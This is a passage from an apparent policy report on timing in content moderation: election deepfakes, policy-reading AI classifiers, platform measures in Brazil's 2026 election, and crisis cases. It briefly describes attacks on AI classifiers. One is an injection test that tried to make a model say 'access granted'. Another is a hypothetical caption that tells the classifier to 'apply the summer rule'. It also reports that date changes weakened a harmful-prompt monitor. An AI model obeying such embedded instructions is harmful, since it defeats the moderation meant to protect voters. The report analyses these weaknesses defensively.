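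A content model may also receive the date without its operator noticing, because many downloadable models come with a template that inserts today's date into every request. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six models on knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, changing only this date. Replacing one plausible date with another switched a median 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. Average accuracy moved by only about two points, because most of the switches cancelled out. Even a one-day change switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of requests processed at once. *Dating the Model* (2026) also studied the effect of the date and used an AI model to check that none of its questions depended on the date.

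Zahran and colleagues found a similar effect in monitors that detect harmful prompts from a small Llama model's internal activity. At a fixed threshold, the monitors missed 2.4% of harmful prompts with the original date and 3.7% to 4.4% with the plausible dates that most affected the model's output. An operator can prevent this by giving the content model the same date in every request and recording that date.

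### Context signals and how they fail

| Signal | Source | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time left | Server clock and election calendar | Wrong time zone, missing run-off or postponed vote |
| Jurisdiction | Official list of candidates | Two people share a name; the poster's location says little about where the voters are |
| Caption | The post | Absent from a forwarded file; may be false |
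| Poster's history | Account records | New accounts have none; someone may have bought or stolen an old one |
| Audience size | Followers and privacy settings | Recommendations and screenshots reach other people |
| Speed of spread | Counts of views and shares | Available only after people have seen the clip; bots can inflate it |
| Satire cues | The clip, caption and account name | Easy to trim off, and easy for a saboteur to add |

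The date is the hardest signal to fake, because a saboteur can choose the caption and the account but can't change the platform's clock or the date of the election. Language models can still miscount the time between dates. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes models as unreliable at counting days across months and leap years without a tool. Code should calculate the hours until the polls close, even when the classifier is a language model that reads a policy.

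Some claims can't be judged without the date. If an election is on Sunday 8 November, "Voting is tomorrow" is true on Saturday but false on Sunday, when a forwarded copy could make people miss the election. The system has to check such a claim against the time when people see it, so it has to check again at midnight.

A model has to judge a caption together with the picture. Detecting misleading combinations, such as an AI-generated protest scene with a caption that names the wrong event, is an open problem according to Guan and colleagues. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) has a model describe the image and the text on it, state what the text implies in that setting, and then decide whether the combination is harmful. A reviewer can see from these steps whether an error was in the description or the inference.

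A caption can also hide instructions to the classifier. In one OpenAI test, a user's message was designed to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted about 73% of the time and the smaller one about 51%. OpenAI ran this as a chat test, which is not how it recommends using the models, so the figures may differ for classification. Still, a caption that reads "the election has been postponed, apply the summer rule" could conceivably mislead a classifier that reads a written policy, though it would not change a threshold that code sets from the election calendar.

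*H* depends on audience size, and the value of 6 assumed 500,000 viewers. If harm is proportional to the number of viewers, a clip likely to reach only 5,000 more people has an *H* of 0.06 and a threshold of 0.94. The platform would then allow almost every clip until it began to spread, so it has to update its audience forecasts often. *C* may also be lower for a small audience, which would bring the threshold back down. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook around the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, suggested having people review the few posts likely to go viral before they attract much attention.

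The classifier should have a separate "unknown" value for missing inputs. A forwarded file may have no caption, account name or audience figure, and a classifier that filled these gaps with average values would treat the file's source as ordinary. That would be a mistake for the trimmed Reyes clip, which is deceptive partly because nobody can see where it came from.

The people who review difficult cases also need to see these signals. According to *Content Moderation Futures*, standard review tools may not show everything relevant, and moderators who spend longer on an ambiguous case may score worse on the metrics their employers use to judge them.

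Satire is hard to detect in general. A detector trained on articles from satirical and ordinary news sites may learn to recognize the sites instead of the jokes, and would then fail on a clip from an unknown account. For satire, the earlier five-question test only requires checking whether the clip contains a cue that it is a joke and whether that cue would survive cropping. Software can check the second point by cutting off the edges and the last few seconds and scoring the clip again. If the score jumps from 0.3 to 0.7, the joke depends on a cue that is easy to remove.

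### Privacy and political profiling

A poster's history helps identify satirists, but it also reveals political views. An account that has mocked Reyes 40 times probably belongs to one of her opponents. A classifier that used this history might learn that opponents of one party post more deceptive clips, and then treat their honest posts more harshly.

Profiles of viewers are even more intrusive. Poulsen and colleagues found that people's politics affect which jokes they take literally, so a platform could estimate *p* more accurately if it knew how each viewer votes. But it would have to record the politics of everyone who might see the clip, and two neighbours could see different posts because they support different parties. The gain in accuracy doesn't justify collecting data about political opinions, which European Union law gives special protection.

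Less intrusive signals can provide much of the same information. A satirist can register an account as satirical, so the platform does not need to analyse old posts. A rough count of viewers who do not follow the account indicates whether strangers are seeing the clip, without identifying any of them. Builders can compare how much harm the classifier's errors cause with and without each personal signal, and drop any signal that makes little difference. They should delete the data for the personal signals they keep once the appeals period ends.

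### How well models follow a written rule

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can list exactly the policy rules that a conversation breaks, which is the central ability of a policy-reading classifier. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, on subjects such as fraud, defamation and privacy. Each conversation comes with three policies, and the 3,000 policies contain 61,699 different rules. The correct list usually has about six rules.

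The easiest policies average 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the average to 29. The hardest policies have a similar structure but use invented terms, so a model can't rely on prior knowledge of safety policies. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's list was exactly right.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terminology |
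|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The middle column is closest to the rule for the Reyes clip, since "satire is exempt until the last days" is an exception with a condition. The safeguard model almost never got a whole policy of this kind right. It did far better when it judged one rule at a time and the researchers had already picked out the relevant parts of the policy. This is a strong reason to ask a model the five satire questions separately and combine the answers in code.

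These percentages understate how well the models would do on a single decision. If errors were independent, a model that judged each of 29 rules with 96% accuracy would get the whole list right about 31% of the time. The benchmark also has no human scores for comparison, contains only text and doesn't include models released since the summer.

Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, despite other evidence that it shouldn't apply. A classifier could therefore wrongly exempt a clip with a false polling date because it is labelled "satire". Models also sometimes attributed statements to the chatbot that it had only quoted or denied, so a classifier might block a newspaper for debunking a fake.

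In a similar test, OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI system. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A fixed-label classifier may therefore be the best tool for a question that stays the same for years, such as whether a voice is synthetic.

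*SafePro* (2026) tested how well models identify unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. Given a policy written for the test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did much better than Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, but general-purpose models instructed to act as safety judges did better still. Being able to change the policy is useful, but the model also needs to know enough about the subject to apply it.

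### How context changes judgments

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how context affects whether people think a chatbot should answer a harmful-looking request, and found a large and statistically significant effect. Models' judgments differed notably from people's, especially those of commercial models in safe contexts. A classifier with the same weakness would give too little weight to evidence that the Reyes clip was a joke.

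Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page describes a benchmark that pairs each of 450 requests with one safe and one unsafe context. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, and seven models agreed with the majority of these judges between 78% and 89% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The requests went to chatbots, so the results are only indirect evidence about posts on a social platform.

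Viewers also differ in what they consider harmful. In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) built 100 profiles from individual people's ratings of hateful comments, then tested filters on 1,702 judgments. Their measure, macro F1, balances wrongful flags against misses in each category. A universal filter scored 61.8%, a single model given the person's profile scored 74.5%, and a team of models given the profile scored 81.5%. The team of models missed two of the 752 comments that raters considered hateful, but flagged 311 of the 950 that they considered acceptable.

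The case for using profiles is weaker than those scores suggest. BERTweet, a conventional classifier without profiles, scored 80.5% on the same dataset in another study, although differences in method make the comparison only a rough one. Hate speech also differs from deception, because a viewer's reaction largely determines whether a comment is offensive to that viewer but not whether Reyes made the announcement.

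The time when a post is harmful can also differ from person to person. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, interviewed 12 people about ordinary content that distressed them, including a woman who saw a friend's pregnancy announcement soon after having a miscarriage. They built a browser extension that blurs, redraws or rewrites the painful part of a post for one user and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. This approach suits personal distress better than election deception, because someone who doesn't know that the Reyes clip is fake won't ask for a filter against it.

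A system can use a different written policy for each broad audience instead of building a profile of each person. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers policies for teenage users, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A company could similarly have one policy for public posts and another for posts to small groups.

There is less research on place. Gajewska and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Masud and colleagues in which location-specific cues changed assessments of harm. In an election, much of the effect of place comes from local laws and candidate lists, which code can look up. A model still has to recognize local references, such as the name of a hospital that closed last year.

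### Tests that change only the date

No published benchmark appears to test whether a moderation system changes its decision correctly when only a post's date changes. The nearest equivalent is *Before You Continue* (2026), which tests whether chatbots notice time limits in everyday advice. In one example, a patient may drink clear fluids only until two hours before arriving for sedation. After that deadline, the patient asks whether to take gulps or small sips of water, and a good answer tells them to stop drinking.

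The benchmark has 3,418 inputs. Where the timing varies, the generator changes only the timestamps of the final message, not its wording. The 13 models tested detected 30.5% of violations overall. Claude Opus 5 detected 84.9%, and no other model reached half. Arithmetic errors explain few of the failures, since the models answered direct questions about elapsed time correctly 92.4% of the time. When the instructions also stated the elapsed time, the detection rate on matched cases rose only from 33.6% to 41.6%.

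A moderation system should do better than the chatbots because its instructions would state the dated rule and ask the model to apply it, whereas the chatbots had to notice the conflict themselves. But the results suggest that a model may not use today's date just because it appears at the top of a long policy. In matched cases, chatbots caught 36.1% of violations when every message had a timestamp and 18.6% when they had only the current time and the time of the earlier event. If a policy-reading classifier has to handle the date, the hours remaining should appear next to the post.

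A benchmark that varies only the date of election posts would also need to update any references to that date within them. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a test on legal documents that changed one date and left other references to it in place. The documents then contradicted themselves, so the test measured the damage to the text instead of the system's ability. A Reyes post captioned "two days to go" would have the same problem if only its timestamp changed.

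### A combined system for the Reyes clip

Given these results, the most promising arrangement uses each design for the part it does best:

1. A fast fixed-label classifier picks out clips that may show a candidate or make a claim about voting. OpenAI already uses small classifiers in this way before sending content to a slower reasoning model. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing power.
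2. A policy-reading classifier answers the content questions one at a time, with the same fixed date in every request. For claims such as "voting is tomorrow", code checks the real date.
3. A calibration step converts the answers into *p* and adjusts for the current share of deceptive clips.
4. Code identifies the election, the kind of fake, the hours left and the likely number of further viewers, then finds the thresholds for labelling and blocking.
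5. The system stores the score, the threshold and the clause that applied. It compares them again when a new period starts or the clip spreads faster than expected, and sends close cases to a person.

Suppose the trimmed copy appears on a popular public page at 23:00 on Saturday 7 November and scores 0.7. The system blocks it because the blocking threshold is 0.27. The satirist's own post scores 0.3, which is close enough to the threshold to go to a reviewer. If the satirist replaces it with a version with "Not real: Reyes never said this" across the middle, the score might fall to 0.02, and the new version could stay up without a further label.

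## Acting on platforms in the last days before a vote

When the trimmed Reyes clip appears on a public page the night before the vote, the platform has several options short of deleting it. It also has more information than the company whose tool made the clip. It can see who has paid to promote a post, how many users have reported it, whether the viewers follow the account and whether other accounts have uploaded the same file. Although a generator can't take back a clip once the user has it, a platform can revise its decision, for example by labeling a post in November that it left alone in August.

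### Labels

A label is the mildest measure, because people can still see and share the post. Between 27 October and 11 November 2020, around the American presidential election, Twitter labelled about 300,000 posts as disputed or potentially misleading. By the company's count, 74% of the people who viewed those posts did so after the label was added. Quote posts, which share a post with an added comment, fell by an estimated 29%, partly because Twitter showed a warning before people shared. Facebook's labels had a smaller effect, cutting reshares of Donald Trump's posts by about 8%, according to its internal figures. None of these figures measure whether anyone stopped believing the posts.

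Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews the company's content decisions, has pushed it towards labelling altered media. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a short video of Joe Biden putting an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter, looped so that he seemed to touch her chest repeatedly. In February 2024 the Board agreed that Meta could leave the video up, because its rule covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they hadn't said. But the Board called the rule incoherent, since faking a person's actions can mislead viewers just as badly as faking their speech. It recommended that Meta label altered media and remove it only if it broke another rule, and Meta largely adopted this that spring.

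In another case, a Facebook page posted a recording less than two weeks before the October 2024 election in Iraqi Kurdistan in which politicians appeared to discuss rigging the vote, much as in the Slovak fake. The Board said in 2025 that Meta should have labelled the recording, and objected that the company didn't automatically label other copies. The Board itself is too slow to help during a campaign. It decided the Biden case nine months after the post, and even its expedited procedure can take up to 30 days.

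### Recommendations and sharing

A platform can leave a post on its author's page but stop recommending it to strangers. Such recommendations supply an average of 36.6% of views in American Facebook Feeds. If the same share applied to the Reyes clip, this measure would cut its audience from 500,000 to about 317,000. The measure suits the hospital clip well because the satirist would keep the followers who understand the joke, but it is poorly suited to a false polling date, which followers can believe as easily as strangers can.

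After the vote on 3 November 2020, as false claims of fraud spread, Facebook changed its ranking to give more weight to its internal scores for the quality of news publishers. Bagchi and colleagues calculated in 2024 that misinformation's share of users' news feeds fell by at least 24% while the emergency measures lasted. They compared different periods, so changes in the news may explain some of the fall. Facebook withdrew many of its measures before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, then restored some of them that day. This is a reason to keep such measures in place until the result is certified.

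From 20 October 2020 until December, Twitter slowed sharing for everybody by prompting users to add a comment before reposting. Plain reposts fell by 23% and reposts with comments rose by 26%, so the two combined fell by 20%. Many of the added comments were a single word. A platform can use such a prompt without judging what is true, but it slows Reyes's denial as much as the fake.

The European Commission recommends several of these measures in its 2024 election guidelines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The guidelines apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The recommended measures include staff who know the local language and politics, changes to recommendation systems and labels on deepfakes. They should start between one and six months before a vote and continue for at least a month after it. The guidelines aren't binding,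 but a company that ignores them may have to show that it has addressed the risks another way. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of the Romanian presidential election, 11 days after a court annulled the first round.

Meta had fewer of these tools for the 2026 American midterms than in 2020. *Content Moderation Futures* records that in January 2025 the company announced it would end third-party fact-checking and greatly reduce its automated detection and demotion of posts. In the United States it turned instead to notes written by users, which appear only after people who usually disagree have rated them helpful. That may not happen in time for a clip posted the night before a vote.

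### Paid promotion

Meta first froze new political ads in 2020, from 27 October until the vote a week later. It did the same in 2022 and 2024 and announced another freeze for the 2026 midterms. Campaigns prepare by running their ads once beforehand. In 2020, some of the ads the Trump campaign had stored this way said, a week early, that election day was "today", and Facebook said these ads broke its rules. The system also blocked ads that it should have allowed. The Biden campaign said this affected thousands of its ads and cost it more than $500,000 in expected donations.

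The freeze probably changes few votes in a normal week. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. But they measured the average effect of all political ads, most of which weren't fakes released too late for a reply.

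The freeze also repeats the mistake of Alabama's election-day ban by blocking replies to late attacks. If a fake of Reyes appears on Saturday, Meta refuses her paid denial because it is a new ad, while an attack on her that ran once in September can keep running. Meta could fix this by exempting ads that answer a specific fake. A permanent ban on political ads, like the one TikTok introduced in 2019, gives attackers no dates to exploit, but it also prevents the victim from buying a reply.

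### Removal deadlines

Removal makes most sense for fake announcements that a candidate has withdrawn and for false voting dates, because a label may not reach everyone and the post has little value once people know it is false. But platforms have to remove these posts quickly. If a fake withdrawal gains 500,000 viewers evenly over six hours and somebody reports it after one hour, about 83,000 people have already seen it, and each further hour it stays up adds about 83,000 more.

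| Who decides | Time from report to removal | People who see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's electoral court, at its fastest | 1 to 2 hours | 167,000 to 250,000 |
| India's election commission | 3 hours | 333,000 |
| Platforms in Ireland's 2025 election, typically | Up to 24 hours | Up to 500,000 |
| California's AB 2655 (blocked) | Up to 72 hours | Up to 500,000 |
| An ordinary Brazilian court | About a month | 500,000 |

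If the clip spreads evenly, each hour of delay adds about 83,000 viewers, whether the platform spends that hour finding the clip or deciding what to do. Real clips don't spread evenly, and if most people see the clip in the first hour, even the Brazilian court would act too late to stop most of them from seeing it.

Both Brazilian figures are estimates that the lawyer Fernando Neisser gave to Courthouse News. The electoral court isn't always that fast. Its order against the football video allowed 24 hours for removal.

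During the April 2026 elections in four Indian states and the territory of Puducherry, parties had to remove unlawful content within three hours of learning about it, according to Babushahi's *Political Parties to remove fake content on social media platforms* (2026). Since February 2026, India's internet rules have also given platforms three hours, instead of 36, to obey a removal order from a court or the government. Officials acted on more than 11,000 posts between 15 March and 18 April, or about 320 a day.

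The commission also said that it had resolved 96% of 310,393 complaints within 100 minutes. Those complaints came through C-Vigil, an app for reporting any breach of the campaign rules. Early in the 2024 general election, about three-quarters of C-Vigil complaints concerned posters and banners, which an official can check in person. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly anyone can judge a video.

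A short deadline also encourages platforms to remove anything doubtful. If a company faces a penalty for leaving a fake up but none for removing a joke, it can best avoid penalties by complying with every complaint. Campaigns can then use complaints to take down real footage of their own candidates, so appeals need to be decided as quickly as complaints.

### A review line for the last 72 hours

Ordinary moderation is already fast but not careful. *Content Moderation Futures* describes moderators who review hundreds of items a day and have seconds to decide on each. A platform needs a separate team for election clips in the last 72 hours before a vote, and shouldn't judge the team's members by how many cases they close.

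Suppose a platform expects 600 election reports a day in one country and allows 15 minutes to review each. The reviews would take 150 hours, or about 19 eight-hour shifts. But reports cluster in the evening, and if a tenth of them arrive in the busiest hour, 15 reviewers have to be working at once. They should speak the local language and recognize the candidates. The platform also needs a lawyer on call, an engineer who can find other copies of a clip, and a manager with the authority to remove a party's post at midnight.

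| Step | Time after the report | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Immediately, for 60 minutes at most | Software stops recommending and resharing a high-scoring clip, but leaves it up |
| First review | Within 30 minutes | A reviewer applies the five satire questions and the dated rule |
| Decision | Within 60 minutes | A second reviewer must agree to any removal; otherwise the hold ends or a label replaces it |
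| Appeal | Within 2 hours of the appeal | Somebody who took no part in the decision reviews it |

The hold gives reviewers time to think while fewer people see the clip. If they do nothing within an hour, the hold should end automatically. Otherwise, the platform will in effect be removing posts.

Reviewers need to see the full clip and the oldest copy on the service, side by side if possible. For the trimmed Reyes clip, that comparison shows the missing last line. They also need the caption, any provenance data, the share of viewers who don't follow the account, the number of hours left to vote and a statement from Reyes if she has made one, but not the poster's political history. For a claim about voting, they need the election authority's current records.

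The person who posted the clip should be able to appeal a removal, and the person shown in it should be able to appeal a refusal to remove it. The satirist should also be able to appeal if the platform has wrongly matched the original with the trimmed copy. If an appeal succeeds, the platform should restore the post and recommend it as widely as before, because otherwise few people may see it before the vote. The election authority should have a direct channel for reporting false voting information. Its complaints about criticism of the government should go through the ordinary queue, and the platform should log them all.

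Suppose the trimmed clip appears at 22:00 on Saturday, somebody reports it at 22:40 and two reviewers remove it at 23:20. On the earlier assumptions, about 111,000 people would have seen it by then, or fewer if the hold worked. If the reviewers instead took the full time allowed by a three-hour deadline from the report, about 306,000 people would have seen it. The review line would cost far more per clip than ordinary moderation, but the platform would need it for only a few days.

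### Brazil's election in October 2026

Brazil's general election was the first national vote under the 72-hour ban on new synthetic content. The best evidence on how platforms behaved concerns two other election rules. One bans paid online election advertising from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The other requires platforms to keep candidates' registered accounts out of their recommendations, with some legal exceptions.

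NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, checked whether platforms followed both rules around the first round on Sunday 4 October. *Big techs descumprem regras eleitorais no dia da votação, diz estudo* (Cardoso, 2026) reports that NetLab found 568 unlawful ads on Meta's services. Kwai, a video app, had 18 active election ads on polling day. NetLab also found one political ad on Google, which has banned such ads in Brazil since 2024. TikTok recommended 18 videos by seven candidates and YouTube recommended 17 by six, but NetLab found no such recommendations on Instagram.

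Another six ads on Meta's services were much more dangerous than most of the 568. They imitated the electoral court and offered people who were ill, had trouble moving about or wanted to avoid heavy rain a way to vote from home or by phone. Brazil has no such option. Some of the ads led to websites that asked for the visitor's taxpayer number, so the motive may have been identity theft, but somebody who believed they had voted by phone would also have had no reason to go to the polling station. A check for ads that claim to come from the electoral court could have caught these on any date.

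It is hard to say how serious the other breaches were, because Cardoso gives no figure for how many people saw the ads and the companies' own records were inconsistent. Some ads that Meta's ad library marked as inactive also appeared in lists of active ads. On Kwai, 45 ads seemed to have had their end dates extended to polling day, but NetLab couldn't fully confirm this because the company's data conflicted. Meta replied that the sample didn't reflect the scale of its work. TikTok said it had removed 348,963 videos in Brazil from June to September under its policies on elections, misinformation and deceptive AI content, but that figure doesn't show how many such videos it missed.

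VigIA, a project of the fact-checking agency Lupa, checked suspicious posts with three detection tools, and researchers then reviewed the results. Bezerra (2026) reports in *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* that VigIA confirmed 920 AI items between 16 August and 28 September. Of these, 554 were deepfakes, often of journalists announcing false news or celebrities endorsing candidates. Only 371 of the 920 carried the required label.

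Ordinary users, including anonymous accounts, posted 525 of the deepfakes, and candidates or parties posted 29. Penalties such as losing a candidacy can therefore deter only a small share of the people who post them. About a quarter of the 920 items were satire or humour, and another quarter were attacks.

An earlier count found much more satire. *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (Balduino, 2026) reports that another observatory classified 250 of 413 AI items from January to mid-August, or about 60%, as satire. Jokes may have given way to serious persuasion as the vote approached, but we can't tell from these figures because the two groups collected and classified posts in different ways.

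By 24 October, VigIA had counted 1,423 items since 16 August, 54% of them unlabelled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). Subtracting the earlier figures leaves 503 new items, of which about 44% had no label, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. This drop may not mean that labelling improved over time, because VigIA still had 969 suspicious posts to examine at the end of September, so many of the 503 may date from before the first round.

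Court cases rose sharply too. Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, counted 9,571 cases about disinformation and irregular digital campaigning up to 1 October, against 3,400 in the same period of 2022. Their share of all electoral cases rose from 4.1% to 11.4%. These percentages imply about 84,000 electoral cases in 2026 and 83,000 in 2022, so the total caseload barely changed. Most of the cases Spagnuolo counted were about irregular online campaigning in general, and many may have had nothing to do with AI. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* counts only 403 decisions about deepfakes since 2020, though they rose by 356% in 2026.

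None of this tells us whether the 72-hour rule worked:

| Evidence | Period | Why it doesn't test the rule |
|---|---|---|
| VigIA's first-round count | 16 August to 28 September | Stops three days before the ban began |
| VigIA's later total | 16 August to 24 October | Doesn't separate posts made during the bans |
| Court cases | To 1 October | Stops on the day the ban began |
| NetLab's monitoring | Around 4 October | Covers ads and recommendations, not new AI content |

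The figures show that people widely ignored the labelling rule throughout the campaign, and that platforms broke simpler timed rules on polling day. A paid ad is much easier to identify than a "new" synthetic video, because the platform knows who bought it and when it ran. If Meta missed 568 ads, it probably missed some AI clips too. To find out, researchers would need hourly counts of new AI posts and their views from before and after the ban began. Nobody seems to have published such counts before the run-off.

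### Orders against named accounts

Before the run-off on 25 October, the court acted against two people rather than a type of content. President Lula's campaign had accused the congressman Nikolas Ferreira and the influencer Pablo Marçal of spreading falsehoods to help his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. On 19 October, Maia (2026), in *TSE*, reported that Judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva had ordered Meta and X to end any privileged treatment of the two men's accounts. He also barred the men from reposting content the court had removed. The order limited paid promotion and set a fine for each unlawful post, according to Brito (2026), in *TSE proíbe Nikolas e Marçal de republicar conteúdos removidos*.

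A second order, published two days before the vote, went further. Grandi (2026), in *TSE exige relatórios da Meta e do X sobre Nikolas e Marçal*, reports that both platforms had to stop recommending the men's election posts to people who didn't follow them. The companies had to report every six hours how many people each post had reached, how it had reached them and what share were followers. They also had to keep a priority channel open to the court on the day before the vote and on polling day. The men faced a fine of R$100,000, about US$20,000, for each post that the court found had broken the rules on disinformation or AI.

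Cueva justified acting in advance by citing earlier rulings against the men's posts, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE proíbe Nikolas e Marçal de publicarem conteúdo falso até a eleição* (2026). He denied that this was prior censorship. The restrictions were milder than suspending the accounts, since followers could still see everything. But the limit on recommendations covered honest election posts as well as false ones, and Cueva acknowledged that the evidence didn't prove the algorithms had improperly favoured the two men. An incumbent president's campaign had requested the restrictions on his opponent's supporters in the last weekend, which left the supporters almost no time to appeal. A court should need stronger evidence than Cueva described before it limits lawful posts.

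The six-hourly reports are more useful as evidence than as protection, because a clip that spreads within six hours may have reached nearly everyone before it appears in a report. The order also did nothing about the ordinary and anonymous users who had posted 95% of the deepfakes in VigIA's first-round count.

### Private messages

Most of these measures fail when the cousin forwards the trimmed clip on WhatsApp. WhatsApp can't read the message, so it can't label the clip or compare it with a copy that Facebook has removed. It also isn't recommending the clip to anyone, so it has no recommendation to switch off, and there is usually no ad to refuse. If a recipient reports the sender, WhatsApp receives the last few messages and can ban the account, but it can't find the clip in other people's chats.

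Researchers can't see these chats either. Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) describes Lupa's first count, which found 282 AI items on social networks and messaging apps in 11 days. Of these, 202 were on Facebook and 62 on Instagram. The figures depend on where Lupa could look, so they don't show that few fakes spread by private message.

The remaining option is to slow the spread of all messages. Before Brazil's 2022 election, WhatsApp agreed to postpone the Brazilian launch of a feature that links many groups together. In 2019, Melo and colleagues simulated forwarding limits using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that limits could delay a message considerably but couldn't stop one that many people wanted to share. A delay is still valuable the night before the vote, because a clip that arrives after the polls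 close can't change a vote.

Seeing fewer fakes may not change what people believe. During the same campaign, Ventura and colleagues asked some Brazilian WhatsApp users to avoid images, audio and video on the app for three weeks. These users saw fewer false rumours but also fewer true stories, and they were no better at telling the two apart.

Reyes's best chance is to send her denial by the same route as the fake. The denial has a small advantage because WhatsApp puts a tighter limit on heavily forwarded messages. Her supporters can spread a new video faster than the cousin's contacts can spread the fake, unless somebody saves the fake and uploads it again, which restarts the count. The denial should be short, give the date and say what is false. It should not replay the clip, because many recipients won't have seen it.

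## Emergencies, unrest, trials and markets, where no calendar gives the date

A company can put an election in its calendar months ahead, but an attack, a flood or a riot starts a dangerous period without notice. Someone has to decide when the period has begun, often while the facts are still unclear, and later when it is over. The danger may last from a few minutes to many months.

### A false explosion near the Pentagon

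On the morning of 22 May 2023, a fake picture, probably AI-generated, of black smoke rising near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. One account that posted it, "Bloomberg Feed", had no connection with the news agency but displayed a blue tick, which Twitter sold for a monthly fee. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 80 points, or roughly 0.25%, between 10:06 and 10:10, and had recovered by 10:13. The local fire department denied at 10:27 that there had been an explosion.

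The fall and recovery took about seven minutes and were over before the official denial. Anyone who sold at the bottom took a loss that no correction could reverse. A rule that applied only after officials declared an emergency would never have taken effect, because nothing had happened at the Pentagon.

Measures that apply all year would have worked better. Twitter could have refused to sell ticks to accounts that posed as news agencies. The maker of the image tool could have put a readable label on every realistic picture of an attack on a real building, because nobody can predict when such a picture will be dangerous.

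American stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, a trigger that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The Pentagon fall was far too small to set this off, but a platform could copy the design by pausing recommendations of a realistic picture of an attack when it starts to spread quickly and no emergency service has confirmed the event. A 15-minute pause from 10:06 would have ended six minutes before the fire department's denial, so 30 minutes would be safer. The pause would also slow pictures of a real attack, which people nearby may need, so it should end as soon as an emergency service confirms the attack.

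### The British riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, in the north of England. False claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and riots followed in many towns. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) concerns three Facebook posts from that period, two of which had images that were probably AI-generated.

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
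|---|---|
| 29 July | The attack; police arrest the attacker |
| 30 July | Police dispute the rumours at noon; the riots begin |
| 31 July | A user posts an image of four Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a toddler in London |
| 4 August | A user posts an image of a giant white man chasing Muslim men, with the time and place of a protest |
| 6 August | Meta designates the UK a temporary high-risk location |
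| 7 August | The riots end |
| 10 August | Date of the protest advertised in the second image |
| 20 August | Meta's designation ends |

Meta's special measures covered only the last two of the nine days of rioting and continued for almost two weeks afterwards. The Oversight Board said the company should have acted in the first hours and days, and overturned Meta's decisions to leave the posts up.

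Starting the special measures earlier might not have removed either image, because they banned calls to bring weapons or to force a way into high-risk places, and neither image contained such a call. Meta's automated systems cleared both images during the riots, and its staff still found no violation when they reviewed them months later, knowing what had happened. A timed rule has to specify what it prohibits as well as when it takes effect. The Board recommended that in-house specialists give ordinary reviewers temporary guidance on what an image means during a particular crisis.

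The meaning of the giant image depends on the date. The Board acknowledged that its hashtag, "EnoughIsEnough", could be a peaceful comment on immigration in another month. But people had used the hashtag to organize the earlier riots, and the caption read "Here we go again". Because the post also gave a time and place and appeared after days of attacks on mosques and asylum hotels, the Board considered it a clear call to violence. The Board found that the toddler image portrayed Muslims in general as violent criminals, which would break Meta's rule on hateful conduct at any time.

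The tools that suit election fakes would have done little here. Nobody thought the giant was real, so a label or a cartoon version would have changed nothing. The earlier model rule for generators would also have allowed the picture, because it permits caricature on any date. In unrest, a picture can be harmful because people agree with its message, whether or not they think it is real.

These images were a small part of the problem. Each had about 1,000 views or fewer, while posts on X speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, migrant, refugee or foreigner had at least 27 million impressions by 30 July. The Board argued that even an obscure post could go viral during unrest like this. That is a reason to review posts quickly, but it is weak evidence that these two did much harm.

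### A fake video in the Israel-Iran war

In June 2025, by contrast, Meta's crisis protocol was already running, but a fake still spread widely. On 15 June, two days into the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings and called it live footage from the Israeli city of Haifa. According to the Oversight Board's March 2026 decision *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, the video had more than 700,000 views.

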